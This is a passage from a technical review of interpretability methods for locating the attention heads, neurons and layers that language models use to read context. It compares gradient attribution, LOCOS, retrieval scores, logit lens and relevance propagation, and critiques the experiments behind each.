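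The gradients mostly fail to predict how much accuracy will fall. Maka and colleagues suggest that raising one attention weight to 0.99 takes attention away from other words that the head needs, which the gradient for that one weight does not reflect. The choice of loss function is a less likely explanation. The recommended loss excludes translations that are already correct, so it does not measure the harm when a change makes them wrong, but a version that includes them did no better. With EuroLLM 1.7B and five context sentences, that version's Spearman correlation among combinations without a gain was −0.076, compared with 0.042 for the recommended loss.

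These failures matter less for choosing which heads to test, because the combinations that clearly helped were near the top of the ranking. Maka and colleagues decided to test the top 3%. For EuroLLM 9B, this leaves about 400 tests and reduces the time on one graphics card from eight months to 175 hours. Computing the gradients took 39 minutes but needed 58 gigabytes of memory, compared with 26 for an ordinary test.

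This saving let them study 50 combinations of model, language and type of ambiguity. Some heads improved accuracy on several kinds of ambiguity and in several languages. But most of the combinations had no full sweep, so they would have missed any useful head outside the top 3% by gradient, except for a few they tested because of their high attention.

Agreement was better on a task with a more sensitive measure. On a name task like Zhang and Wang's, EuroLLM 1.7B was right 99.9% of the time, so Maka and colleagues replaced accuracy with the difference between the two names' logits and chose a loss that closely matches it. Over all combinations, the Pearson correlation was 0.670 and the Spearman correlation was 0.686. Some of the weak agreement in translation may therefore come from using gradients of probabilities to predict accuracy, which changes only when the model switches from one word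 to another.

These scores are all averages over thousands of examples. When Maka and colleagues varied the attention of three heads from 0.01 to 0.99, the average gradient changed steadily, but the gradients for individual examples rose and fell and sometimes changed sign. A head that ranks highly over a dataset may therefore have had little effect on a particular answer, and the gradient on that answer alone is a less reliable guide to the head's effect.

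## Can the heads that use the context be found from forward passes alone?

Every forward pass computes each head's attention weights and output. If these were enough to identify the heads that use the context, we could score all 1,024 heads without backward passes or ablations. Researchers usually try to do this by hiding a short passage, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asking a question that only the needle answers. They then look for heads that respond to the needle while the model generates its answer.

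### The retrieval score rewards copying

Wu and colleagues proposed a widely used score of this kind, the retrieval score, in 2025. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) restate it as two conditions in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. A head gets credit for a generated token if the position it attends to most is inside the needle and holds that same token. When the model writes "21", a head that attends most to the "21" in the recap gets credit, but a head that attends most to "field goal" does not. Researchers call heads that often get credit "retrieval heads".

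The score fails when the model has to infer the answer. Suppose a long document mentions that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question is who has been to France. When the model outputs "Yuki", a head may be attending to "Tower". By the middle layers, the vector at "Tower" can also contain information about who lives next to it, so the head can use that vector to help produce "Yuki". But the score doesn't count this contribution, because the attended token and the output token don't match.

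Gema and colleagues call this non-literal retrieval and study it with NoLiMa, a set of needle questions that require understanding the needle's meaning. The top head's average retrieval score was 0.97 on ordinary needle questions and 0.03 on NoLiMa. The answer itself may still be in the text, since nobody could infer the name Yuki from a landmark, but the model has to infer which name to give.

Even for literal copying, the choice of heads depends on how the score is defined. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, compared two versions. One counts how often a head's highest attention weight falls on the needle just before the answer, and the other measures how much the answer's tokens attend back to the needle. Of all the heads that either version selected, both selected 22% in Qwen2.5-7B and 47% in OLMo-2-7B. If each version selects 100 heads, a 22% overlap means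 36 heads in common.

Yet masking the 87 heads that the first version found in one model reduced the model's accuracy on needle questions from 100% to 0%, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. A large effect from masking many heads together is therefore weak evidence about any one of them.

### LOCOS scores what a head writes

Gema and colleagues illustrate the problem with two heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". The first has an attention weight of 0.30 but adds nothing to the logit of "Yuki", while the second has a weight of 0.08 and adds 1.3. A score based on attention selects the first head, whereas their method, Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), selects the second.

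LOCOS builds on direct logit attribution, which measures how much a component adds to a token's logit if we ignore all later layers. In the earlier notation, a head that gives position $j$ a weight of $a_j$ writes the vector $a_j\, x_j W_{OV}$ from that position. Its contribution to the logit of the answer token $y$ is

$$\phi_j = a_j\, (x_j W_{OV}) \cdot u_y,$$

where $u_y$ is the vector for token $y$ in the model's output matrix. The contribution is large only if the head both attends to the position and writes something that points towards the answer.

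Some heads raise the answer's logit regardless of the needle, for example because they favour common names. LOCOS therefore subtracts what the head contributes from an average stretch of the remaining text of the same length. If the needle has $n$ of the $N$ tokens, the contrast is

$$\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j.$$

In a hypothetical example, a head adds 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki" from a 12-token needle and 58.3 from the other 2,988 tokens in the context. An average stretch of 12 other tokens contributes $58.3 \times 12/2988 \approx 0.23$, so the contrast is about 4.5. The head scores high even though over 90% of its contribution comes from outside the needle, because the contrast compares contributions per token.

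The full procedure is:

1. Run the model on the test prompts and keep those where its response contains more than half of the words in the correct answer.
2. At each correct answer token, compute $\phi_j$ for every head and position.
3. Compute the contrast for each head.
4. Average the contrasts over all answer tokens in all the remaining prompts.

Each answer token has equal weight, so prompts with longer answers count for more. LOCOS also measures heads only at the positions where the model writes the answer, so a head that moves information from "Yuki" to "Tower" within the needle gets no credit, even if the answer depends on it.

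### Ablating the top heads

To test the ranking, Gema and colleagues ablated the top heads in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families. They replaced each head's query vector, which determines where it attends, with an average query from 50 other prompts. The head still produces an output, but its attention no longer depends on the current prompt's query and spreads almost evenly over the context.

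They then asked 800 new NoLiMa questions and scored the responses with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct answer appears in the response in the right order. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 before any ablation. Ablating random heads left its score between 0.358 and 0.402. The table shows the results for targeted ablations, where a lower score means the method found more important heads.

| How the heads were chosen | 5 heads | 50 heads |
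|---|---|---|
| Retrieval score on NoLiMa prompts | 0.428 | 0.337 |
| Retrieval score on ordinary needle prompts | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |

Fifty heads are about 4% of the model's total. With fifty heads, LOCOS also brought the scores of four of the other five models close to zero, and Qwen3-32B's score to 0.077.

LOCOS measures what heads write and also replaces token matching with a contrast between positions, so these results do not show how much of the improvement comes from each change. Gema and colleagues separated the two by computing the same contrast from attention weights alone. Ablating the top 50 heads by this score reduced Qwen3-8B's performance to 0.148. On the same prompts, the contrast alone therefore accounts for more than half of the difference between the retrieval score and LOCOS.

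The attention-only version did about as well as LOCOS on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B, and worse on Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-12B. It did better on Gemma-3-27B, where ROUGE-L with 20 heads ablated was 0.118 for the attention-only version and 0.369 for LOCOS.

Attention was the better guide for this model, possibly because direct logit attribution ignores later layers. Gema and colleagues tried to correct for those layers with a tuned lens, a linear map trained for each layer to predict the model's final output from that layer's activations. It closed much of the gap when they ablated many heads but made the choice of the first few heads worse. It also identified two heads in layer 11 that LOCOS had missed. A linear map cannot reproduce what the MLPs do, so a head whose output becomes useful only after a later MLP may still score near zero.

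### Is the test circular?

LOCOS selects heads that write towards the correct answer. Removing them might lower the answer's logit even if they played no part in reading the context, and the ablation results would then follow almost by definition from how the heads were selected.

Gema and colleagues respond by ablating the 50 lowest-ranked heads, which they describe as also contributing strongly to the answer, but mostly from outside the needle. ROUGE-L stayed near its original level, as it did when they ablated random heads. If ablating any strong contributors were enough to do damage, ROUGE-L should have fallen.

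This reply has two weaknesses. A head can also have a negative score because it writes against the answer when it reads the needle, and removing such a head should help the model. The type of ablation also matters. A head that draws its contribution from across the context may lose little of it when its attention is made nearly even, whereas a head that depends on 12 particular tokens loses almost all of it. Setting the outputs of both groups to zero would be a fairer comparison.

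Better evidence comes from questions that need no context. Gema and colleagues tested the models on naming the country a city belongs to, answering 100 popular trivia questions, and doing simple sums. Accuracy stayed close to normal when they ablated the top LOCOS heads, so these heads are not generally necessary for producing answers. To compare methods, they subtracted the relative drop in accuracy on these questions from the relative drop in ROUGE-L on NoLiMa. For example, if ROUGE-L fell from 0.4 to 0 and accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, the difference would be 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. LOCOS had the highest maximum difference in all six models.

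Ablating these heads also reduced performance on ordinary needle questions in five of the six models, though less steeply than on NoLiMa, so the heads are not specific to inference either.

Results on other tasks were mixed. Ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 55% to 8% on MuSiQue and from 62% to 20% on BABILong, where the model has to track objects as characters carry them around. But LOCOS caused the largest drop in only six of the 12 combinations of model and task. On MuSiQue, ablating the heads with the highest retrieval scores lowered accuracy more in both Gemma models and OLMo. On BABILong, the same ablation slightly raised accuracy in three models, while the LOCOS ablation lowered it in all six. Heads that score well on one kind of test prompt may therefore not matter most on another.

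### LOCOS and activation patching pick different heads

All these ablations remove groups of heads. To compare LOCOS with the measured effects of single heads, Gema and colleagues ran activation patching on two models. They removed or scrambled the needle, restored one head's activation from the intact run, and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose relative to its strongest competitor's.

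LOCOS and patching shared only two of their ten highest-ranked heads on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B. Two random selections of ten from Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads would share about 0.1 on average, so the agreement is well above chance. Both methods favoured late layers on Qwen3-8B, which suggests LOCOS finds the right region of the model more reliably than the right heads.

On Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS also ranked several heads in the first layer highly, but patching did not. Gema and colleagues suggest that later layers may change or cancel the direct contribution of these heads before it reaches the output, or that the heads may belong to a group in which others can compensate for the loss of any one.

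The second explanation does not fit this test well. Compensation hides a head's effect when we remove the head from an intact run. Gema and colleagues instead restored heads to a damaged run, which misses heads that work only in combination.

LOCOS may still work for choosing which heads to patch, despite the low overlap. Patching's top ten heads would only need to be somewhere in LOCOS's top 50 or 100.

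### Attention that responds to the evidence

Other researchers have tried to improve attention scores without examining the heads' outputs. *MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) looks for evidence in documents that mix text and images. It compares two ways to choose heads on 90 prompts with labelled evidence, 30 each for text, images and both together.

The first method, mean attention, divides a head's average attention to the evidence by its average attention to the whole document, which takes one forward pass per prompt. The second method takes two passes per prompt. It replaces the evidence with text or images from another document, runs the model again, and measures how far the head's attention to those positions falls. A head that gives both the evidence and its replacement a weight of 0.4 scores zero, because it attends to those positions regardless of what they contain.

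The paper calls the second score causal mediation analysis, but the score measures a change in attention, not in the output. A head could stop attending to the evidence after the swap even if it wrote nothing useful before the swap. Like the contrast in LOCOS, the swap removes attention unrelated to the evidence.

The study's model, Qwen3-VL-30B, has 1,536 heads. The reported overlaps imply that the top 20 heads for text and the top 20 for images shared 11 heads under the second score and seven under mean attention. The paper cites this as a reason to prefer the second score. Shared heads are convenient for a method that needs one set for both text and images, but the overlap is not evidence that those heads affect the answer.

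Averaging attention over the selected heads located the evidence better than prompting the same model to name it, with F1 scores of 0.596 against 0.485 for text and 0.776 against 0.617 for images. However, another model had written the questions and answers from chosen passages, so the test shows that attention can find the evidence for a given answer (corroborative attribution), but not that it can find what caused the model's own answer.

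Both scores also favour heads with concentrated attention, because each is multiplied by an entropy-based weight that is 1 if all the attention is on one token and 0 if it is spread evenly. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that concentration can be misleading in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts values in tables and has three heads in each of its 18 layers.

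On a synthetic task with the formula $y = ab + c$, two heads in the first layer had the same low entropy, about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ablating one of them had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, the largest of any head in the model, while ablating the other had almost no effect. Concentrated attention alone therefore does not establish that a head matters. Low entropy was still somewhat informative, since the important head also had its most concentrated attention in the layer where patching it restored the most. The study used only two synthetic datasets and no language, so it cannot show how common such mismatches are in language models. AttnAttrib used entropy more safely, to choose among heads that patching had already identified.

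### Heads that both read and write

In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) scored reading and writing separately, then tested which predicts the effect of ablation. They gave four vision-language models prompts with several photographs and a question about one of them, such as the one with a zebra.

A pointer head places the most attention on the right image. The best pointer head in each model did this in 87% to 92% of prompts, compared with 18% by chance. To test whether a head writes information that identifies the right image, Park and colleagues trained a small classifier for each head to pick that image out of 1,200 candidates from the head's output alone. Accuracy was 47% to 60% for the best heads and 8% to 10% for the typical head. This second score can't be computed from forward passes alone, because it requires training 1,152 classifiers for each model.

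Only 35 to 47 of the top 100 heads were the same under both criteria, though two random selections would share about nine. Park and colleagues then divided the heads into those in both lists, only in the pointer list or only in the writer list, and set the outputs of up to 30 heads from each group to zero. They did this on a separate set of yes-or-no questions about one image among several.

Ablating heads that were on both lists lowered accuracy most consistently. Ablating pointer heads not on the writer list had a smaller and less regular effect, and ablating heads only on the writer list had about the same effect as ablating random ones. A head's output can thus contain information about the right image that the rest of the model does not use. LOCOS applies a narrower test because it counts only the part of a head's output that points towards the answer token.

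These results support combining the two signals. However, heads in both lists may also be stronger pointers than heads in the pointer list alone, which could explain part of their larger effect. Comparing heads with equal pointer scores would test this.

### Direct logit attribution on a single prompt

LOCOS averages contributions over many prompts, but they can also be computed for a single prompt. In the running example, one forward pass gives a contribution for each combination of 1,024 heads, 50 sentences and 100 response tokens, or about 5 million contributions. Adding them over heads gives a score for each sentence, and adding them over sentences gives a score for each head. The same pass can therefore be used for both context attribution and component localisation, as long as the heads affect the output mainly by the direct route.

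Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, use these contributions when a system prompt and a user give conflicting instructions, such as to answer in English and to answer in French. Their method, V-Steer, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and find the first token it would write, such as the French "Je".
2. For each head, add up the direct contributions to that token's logit from the system instruction and from the user's instruction.
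3. Select the heads where the user's instruction contributes more by some margin.
4. In those heads, scale up the stored value vectors of the system instruction and scale down those of the user's, then let the model continue.

An earlier steering method tested each candidate head on a validation set, which could take up to 1,024 tests. V-Steer needs one pass over the prompt. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, V-Steer raised the share of responses that followed the system instruction from 6.6% to 85.6%. Adding a sentence telling the model to always follow the instruction raised it only to 10.8%.

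This is good evidence that editing the selected heads together can change the output, but weaker evidence that the attribution identified the right heads, because step 4 directly strengthens one instruction and weakens the other wherever it is applied. The scores also cover only the first token, which works for a choice of language but would miss a conflict that appears later in the response.

An alternative to direct logit attribution is gradient times activation, which attribution patching uses to estimate zero ablation. It multiplies a head's output by the gradient of the logit instead of the fixed vector $u_y$, so it includes the influence of later layers. If a head in layer 10 writes a signal that an MLP in layer 20 turns into "Je", the head's direct contribution may be zero while its gradient score is large. But if that MLP is saturated, the gradient score is also close to zero. The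 two scores agree best in the last few layers, where little computation remains between the head and the output.

### Labelled prompts and their cost

The scores differ in how many prompts they need and in what someone must know about each prompt. The table compares their requirements for a model with 1,024 heads with those of a sweep of real ablations on 200 prompts.

| Score | What someone must know | Prompts | Forward passes |
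|---|---|---|---|
| V-Steer | Where the two instructions are | The prompt itself | 1 |
| Mean attention | Where the evidence is | 90 | 90 |
| Change in attention after a swap | Where the evidence is | 90 | 180 |
| LOCOS | Where the needle is, and the answer | 300 per question | 300 per question |
| Ablation of every head | The answer | 200 | 204,800 |

The figure for LOCOS comes from combining ten context lengths, ten needle positions and three names for each NoLiMa question. A program can generate these prompts, so no one has to label them by hand, but LOCOS discards those the model gets wrong. Labels for real documents are harder to obtain. AT2 learns its head coefficients without labels, but this takes about 64,000 forward passes.

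### Screening heads before patching them

Like the gradient estimates in the previous section, these rough scores can rank all the heads so that only the best candidates need patching. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* to find heads that copy a domain name or IP address from a short record in the prompt, in five models with 128 to 1,152 candidate heads each.

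In their first stage, however, they ablated every head instead of using a rough score. They set each head's output to zero in turn and measured how far the log-probability of the answer's first token fell, using 200 prompts for each type of question. They then patched the top 50 heads in both directions. One test replaced a head's output with its output from a run that asked a different question about the same record. The other inserted the head's original output into that second run, to see whether the address became more likely even though the question didn't ask for it.

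To exclude heads that matter for any answer, they also measured the effect of ablation on three kinds of control question: what category the record belongs to, what "IP" stands for, and a sum with no record. If ablating a head lowered the log-probability by 2.0 on the address question and by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1 on the controls, its selectivity would be 2.0 minus the control mean of 0.3, or 1.7. They kept up to 20 heads with positive selectivity and the strongest patching results. They then removed heads whose activations also reacted to network vocabulary without a record, which left one to nine heads per model.

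For a model with 1,024 heads, screening on the address questions alone takes 204,800 forward passes. Patching 50 heads in both directions takes about 20,000. A screening score that needed only one pass per prompt would remove about 90% of this compute.

Even a full sweep can miss heads that compensate for each other, so Kadir and colleagues ran a second search that ablates a growing group of heads, adding at each step the one that causes the largest further drop. This can reveal a head whose effect appears only after another is ablated. But the search considered only the top 30 heads from the first sweep, so it could still miss two heads that fully compensate for each other.

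For a single answer, avoiding the backward pass saves little compute. In the running example, scoring the heads with one forward pass and then patching 50 of them takes about 52 passes, compared with about 54 if the heads are scored with attribution patching instead. The better screening method is therefore the one that ranks the important heads higher.

The evidence so far favours gradients. Attribution patching found 95% of the 20 most important heads for GPT-2 on the name task, while only two or three of the top ten heads found by LOCOS were also in the top ten for activation patching. These figures come from different models, tasks and kinds of patching, so they are not directly comparable. Forward-only scores have a clearer advantage on long contexts, where the backward pass may not fit in memory.

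## Can the neurons and layers that use the context be found without integrated gradients?

Attention heads carry information from the document to the answer, and MLPs then process it. The model in the running example has 14,000 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 448,000 in total. Ablating them one at a time would take one forward pass per neuron. At a tenth of a second per pass, that is more than 12 hours for a single answer.

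In *IRCAN*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) used integrated gradients (IG) to look for neurons that process context. They wanted to fix cases where a model ignores its prompt. For example, they told LLaMA-2-7B that India had overtaken China as the most populous country, but the model still answered "China".

Their method first runs the model on the question alone and records a neuron's activation, $v_q$. It then adds the context and records the new activation, $v_c$. With the context in place, it moves the neuron from $v_q$ to $v_c$ in 20 steps and averages the gradient of $P$, the probability of the answer that the context supports:

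$$\text{score} = (v_c - v_q) \int_0^1 P'\big(v_q + \alpha (v_c - v_q)\big)\, d\alpha.$$

As with heads, giving every neuron its own path would take more compute than patching each one directly, here 60 times as much. Moving all the neurons in a layer together reduces the total to 1,920 forward passes, and moving all layers at once to 60, but the scores then no longer measure each neuron's effect on its own.

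For each example, Shi and colleagues discard neurons that score below a threshold and list the 20 highest-scoring ones. They keep the 1 to 16 neurons that appear on the most lists and multiply their weights by a factor between 2 and 20. They tune the number of neurons and the factor on half of the data and test on the other half.

In their main test, the model must end a well-known proverb with an unusual word, such as "returned" instead of "forgotten" after "Long absent, soon". The table shows the results before and after strengthening the neurons, along with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

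| Model | Proverbs, before | Proverbs, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 23.2% | 24.7% | 17.7% | 18.1% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 24.5% | 56.1% | 13.6% | 12.7% |
| Amber (7B) | 25.0% | 41.2% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 20.3% | 47.8% | 50.7% | 36.9% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 27.1% | 52.2% | 23.1% | 12.4% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the change rarely affects general abilities, but two of the five models lost more than 10 points in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues point out that a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, so strengthening it for one task can interfere with others.

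Strengthening or zeroing the same number of random neurons left accuracy on the proverbs close to that of the unmodified model. So strengthening the selected neurons can make a model follow its prompt, but this does not show that the unmodified model relied on them. Zeroing them is a better test. Shi and colleagues report that this caused a large drop in accuracy, but they describe the drop relative to the strengthened model. The unmodified models were right on only 20% to 27% of the proverbs, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

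The gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions, where the context only implied the answer. On one set, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct improved from 57.4% to 57.9%, while a method that amplifies the difference between the model's predictions with and without the context reached 69.6%. Shi and colleagues compared their neurons only with random ones, so a simpler score might have found the same neurons.

### Conductance

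IG can also be applied to neurons by moving the input instead of the neuron. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2019) proposed this in *How Important Is a Neuron?* and called the resulting score conductance. For a neuron with activation $y$, it is

$$\text{Cond}_y = \sum_i (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The product of the two derivatives is the part of the input's effect that passes through the neuron. One backward pass gives the first derivative for all neurons at once, but the second requires a separate backward pass for each neuron. With 50 steps, this would take over 22 million backward passes.

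The second derivative is unnecessary, though. Multiplying each input's movement by its effect on the neuron and adding up the results gives the neuron's own rate of change along the path, $dy/d\alpha$. Therefore

$$\text{Cond}_y = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\, \frac{dy}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} g_k\, (y_k - y_{k-1}),$$

where $y_k$ is the activation at step $k$ and $g_k$ is the gradient of the output with respect to it. If the activation goes from 0 to 2 to 3 and the gradients are 0.5 and 0.1, the conductance is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1.1$. The forward passes already compute every activation, so 50 steps take about as much compute as 150 forward passes for all neurons together.

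If only the document's embeddings vary, conductance measures each neuron's contribution to the document's effect on the answer. The scores of one layer's neurons don't add up to the whole effect, because the residual stream also carries information around the MLP.

### RelP changes the backward pass

RelP, the variant of relevance propagation for neurons, needs only one backward pass. It multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between two prompts by a modified gradient:

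$$\text{score} = (v - v')\, \frac{\partial \tilde{m}}{\partial v}.$$

Here $v$ and $v'$ are the activations on the original and the altered prompt. The tilde marks a version of the model with the same outputs but simpler gradients. In the backward pass, Arora and colleagues hold constant the divisor in each normalisation step, the attention weights, and the sigmoid inside the activation function.

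That activation function, SiLU, multiplies its input by the sigmoid of the input, so holding the sigmoid constant is the same as applying the identity rule of layer-wise relevance propagation. At SiLU's lowest point, the derivative is zero, but this rule gives a slope of 0.22.

A fourth rule halves the gradient wherever a model multiplies two signals, as recent models do in their MLPs, so that the product is not counted twice. If the signals are 2 and 3, each is credited with 3 instead of 6.

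Arora and colleagues compared RelP with ten-step IG on Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose the right form of a verb in four kinds of sentence, such as "The parents are" and "The secretaries near the cars have". They altered each prompt by switching its subject between singular and plural. They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the top ones on 40 new pairs.

The test has two parts. They first keep only the selected neurons and set all others to their average activations. If $m$ is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verbs, then

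$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{selected neurons only}) - m(\text{no neurons})}{m(\text{all neurons}) - m(\text{no neurons})}.$$

Suppose the difference is 4 in the intact model, 0 with every neuron set to its average, and 3.8 with only the selected neurons active. Faithfulness is then 0.95. The second measure sets the selected neurons to their averages and keeps the rest active. If the difference falls to 0.2, this measure is 0.05, so the search missed little. Arora and colleagues call it completeness, but it is unrelated to the IG axiom of that name.

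Both measures were nearly perfect with about 200 neurons selected by RelP, and IG needed more neurons to do as well. RelP was also better at scoring neurons without an altered prompt, using zero as the baseline, and at scoring connections between neurons. For each pair of prompts, RelP uses the compute of about four forward passes, and ten-step IG uses the compute of 31.

This is direct evidence that a single backward pass can replace IG for selecting neurons, but IG might have done better with more than ten steps, since Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300. The attention heads also kept working throughout the test, so the 200 neurons did not produce the right verb alone. As with FlashTrace, the attention weights are held fixed, so a neuron gets no credit for directing a later head to the right sentence. That matters more for a question about a long document than for a verb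 a few words after its subject.

### Reading heads and MLPs through the logit lens

Li and colleagues, who introduced ARC-JSD, extended it from sentences to components. It needs no gradients:

1. Use the sentence scores to find the most influential sentence.
2. Run the model on the original response with and without that sentence.
3. At each response token, convert the output of every head and every MLP into a distribution over next tokens. This conversion, called the logit lens, applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate vector as if it were the final one.
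4. For each component, compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between its two distributions, and add up the results over the response.

Suppose a head's output gives "21" a probability of 0.3 with the field-goal sentence and 0.02 without it. If we group all other tokens together, this difference adds 0.12 bits to the head's score.

Step 1 takes 51 forward passes in the standing example, including the two that step 2 needs. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, converting 1,024 head outputs at 100 response tokens takes about as much arithmetic as six forward passes, and the method does this twice. The total is equivalent to about 63 forward passes, most of them used to find the sentence.

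The score shows that a component's output changed, but not whether the change affected the answer or helped it. The logit lens usually normalises a vector before applying the output matrix. If we normalise a head's output this way, a head that writes almost nothing can score as highly as one that writes a lot.

Li and colleagues tested the scores by masking ten heads at a time and measuring how much the model's response distribution changed, using Jensen-Shannon divergence. The average divergence was 2.23 ± 0.12 for the ten highest-scoring heads and 1.53 ± 0.76 for ten random ones. This is weak evidence that the scores find the heads that matter, because masking random heads had over two-thirds of the effect, and the difference between the two averages is smaller than the reported spread for random heads.

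A second test tried to reduce errors by weakening five high-scoring heads and MLPs when they seemed to push the model away from its response. To detect this, Li and colleagues used the logit lens to find the top token before and after a component adds its output, and checked whether that token moved closer to the response token. They call this change the semantic gain, $G$, and multiply the component's output by

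$$0.7 + 0.3 \times \text{sigmoid}(G).$$

They describe this factor as close to 0.7 when $G$ is negative. But $G$ is a difference between two cosine similarities, so it can't fall below −2, and the factor can't fall below about 0.74. At $G = -0.1$, the factor is 0.84.

They used 200 HotpotQA questions that Qwen2-7B had answered wrongly, and counted how often an answer contradicted the truth although the top-ranked sentence contained it:

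| Components weakened | Contradictions | F1 score for facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 76.1 |
| Five with high JSD scores | 8.2% | 75.9 |
| Five at random | 12.7% | 69.4 |

The random control makes this stronger evidence than the masking test. But the gate also uses the semantic gain, so we can't credit the improvement to the JSD scores alone. None of the three contradiction rates corresponds to a whole number out of 200, so they may be averages over several runs.

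Li and colleagues also report rank correlations between the two scores and a combined ranking, but the values range from 6.65 to 8.06, and a correlation cannot exceed 1. Even if the decimal points are misplaced, some agreement is guaranteed because the combined ranking averages the two rankings it is compared with.

They also ablated each component of Qwen2-1.5B separately and found that ablating those with higher JSD scores reduced attribution accuracy more. This test is closer to the exhaustive ablation that the scores are meant to replace. However, attribution accuracy measures whether the method still finds the annotated sentence, not whether the answer becomes less likely.

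### Neurons that respond to misleading examples

Another way to find such neurons is to compare their activations with and without the context. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with prompts that contain several worked examples of a false rule, followed by a question about the real world. The model, Qwen3-4B, often follows the false rule. They looked for neurons that the examples activate and that push the model towards the false answer.

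For each neuron, they measure its activation $a$ just before the first token where the two possible answers differ, with and without the examples. They then multiply the change by the neuron's direct effect on the two tokens' logits:

$$O = \text{mean}\Big[(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})\; w \cdot (u_{\text{real}} - u_{\text{false}})\Big].$$

The vector $w$ is the neuron's output per unit of activation, and $u_{\text{real}}$ and $u_{\text{false}}$ are the two tokens' vectors in the output matrix. If the examples raise the activation from 0.5 to 2, and each unit of activation lowers the real answer's logit by 0.2 relative to the false one's, the prompt contributes −0.3.

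The final score is also higher for neurons whose activation changes consistently across prompts. It multiplies the size of $O$ by the average change in activation divided by its standard deviation, and by the share of prompts where the change has its usual sign. Candidates are limited to neurons where the change has this sign in at least 60% of prompts. The search takes two forward passes per case, or 972 for the 486 cases that Li, Liu and colleagues used to choose neurons. They considered only layers 24 to 35, the last third of the model, because direct effects on the output are easier to interpret there.

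They tested the neurons on 209 new cases by replacing the neurons' activations with those from the prompt without examples. They compared this with five sets of random neurons from the same layers whose activations responded about as strongly and consistently to the examples. The table shows how far the real answer's logit rose relative to the false one's.

| Neurons replaced | Selected neurons | Range of the five control sets |
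|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.024 | −0.005 to 0.006 |
| 20 | 0.047 | 0.001 to 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.069 | −0.020 to 0.011 |

The matched controls are stricter than the random neurons in *IRCAN*, and the selected neurons had a larger effect than every control set. But replacing 50 neurons raised the odds of the real answer over the false one by only about 7%. One of the reported standard errors is 0.035, so even the largest effect may be only about two standard errors above zero.

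The direct scores also greatly overstate the effect of replacement. The top three neurons have $O$ values of −1.028, −0.045 and −0.080. If these were changes in logits, replacing them would raise the real answer by about 1.15, but replacing the top five neurons raised it by only 0.024. One likely reason is that $O$ leaves out the final normalisation, which divides by the size of the whole residual stream. Later layers may also compensate. Either way, the scores can be used to rank neurons but not to estimate the size of their effects.

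### Finding neurons from the weights

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, searches for neurons almost without running the model. The method covers six heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that spread their attention over hundreds of words. Gibson approximates the attention weight of such a head on position $i$ as

$$a_i \approx \frac{p_i\, c(x_i)}{\sum_j p_j\, c(x_j)},$$

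where $p_i$ depends mainly on the position and $c(x_i)$ on the word there. This approximation typically moves about 5% of the attention to the wrong positions.

The denominator is an average over many words, so it changes little between ordinary texts. Gibson measures it on one calibration text and treats it as a constant. Each word in the vocabulary then has a fixed effect on each neuron, which can be calculated from the weights. A neuron's total input from the six heads is approximately the sum of these effects over the text, weighted by position.

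To find neurons that respond to context, Gibson scores each neuron by the 20th-largest absolute effect that any word has on it, and keeps at least 100 neurons with high scores. One of them appears to distinguish Commonwealth from American English, because "favour", "centre" and "colour" have strong positive effects on it, while "favor", "center" and "color" have strong negative ones. This neuron was not active on the calibration text, so recording activations on that text alone would have missed it.

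On 1,000 random web texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the six heads' actual contribution to a neuron's input. It left 14% of the variation unexplained, whereas a best-fitting line with this correlation would leave 10%, so some predictions were systematically too high or too low. For example, it underestimated the contribution for Bible passages, where common words such as "the" and "of" have an unusual frequency.

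The test always put the word "the" at the current position. It also measured what reaches a neuron, not how the neuron affects the output, so a neuron could recognise British spelling perfectly without affecting an answer about field goals. The method suits the style or subject of a whole text better than a single fact, because attention is spread so widely that one word gets only a tiny share.

It has not been extended to deeper layers either, where the vector at each position already contains information from other words. It also doesn't cover rotary position embeddings, which encode position by rotating the query and key vectors. Zhang and colleagues note that most recent models use these embeddings. With them, a head's preference between two words can change with position, so the formula no longer separates the two factors.

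### What the logit lens misses in early layers

Of these alternatives, only RelP was compared directly with IG on the same neurons. The studies of ARC-JSD's component scores, context-induction neurons and weight-based neurons do not test whether IG would have selected the same components.

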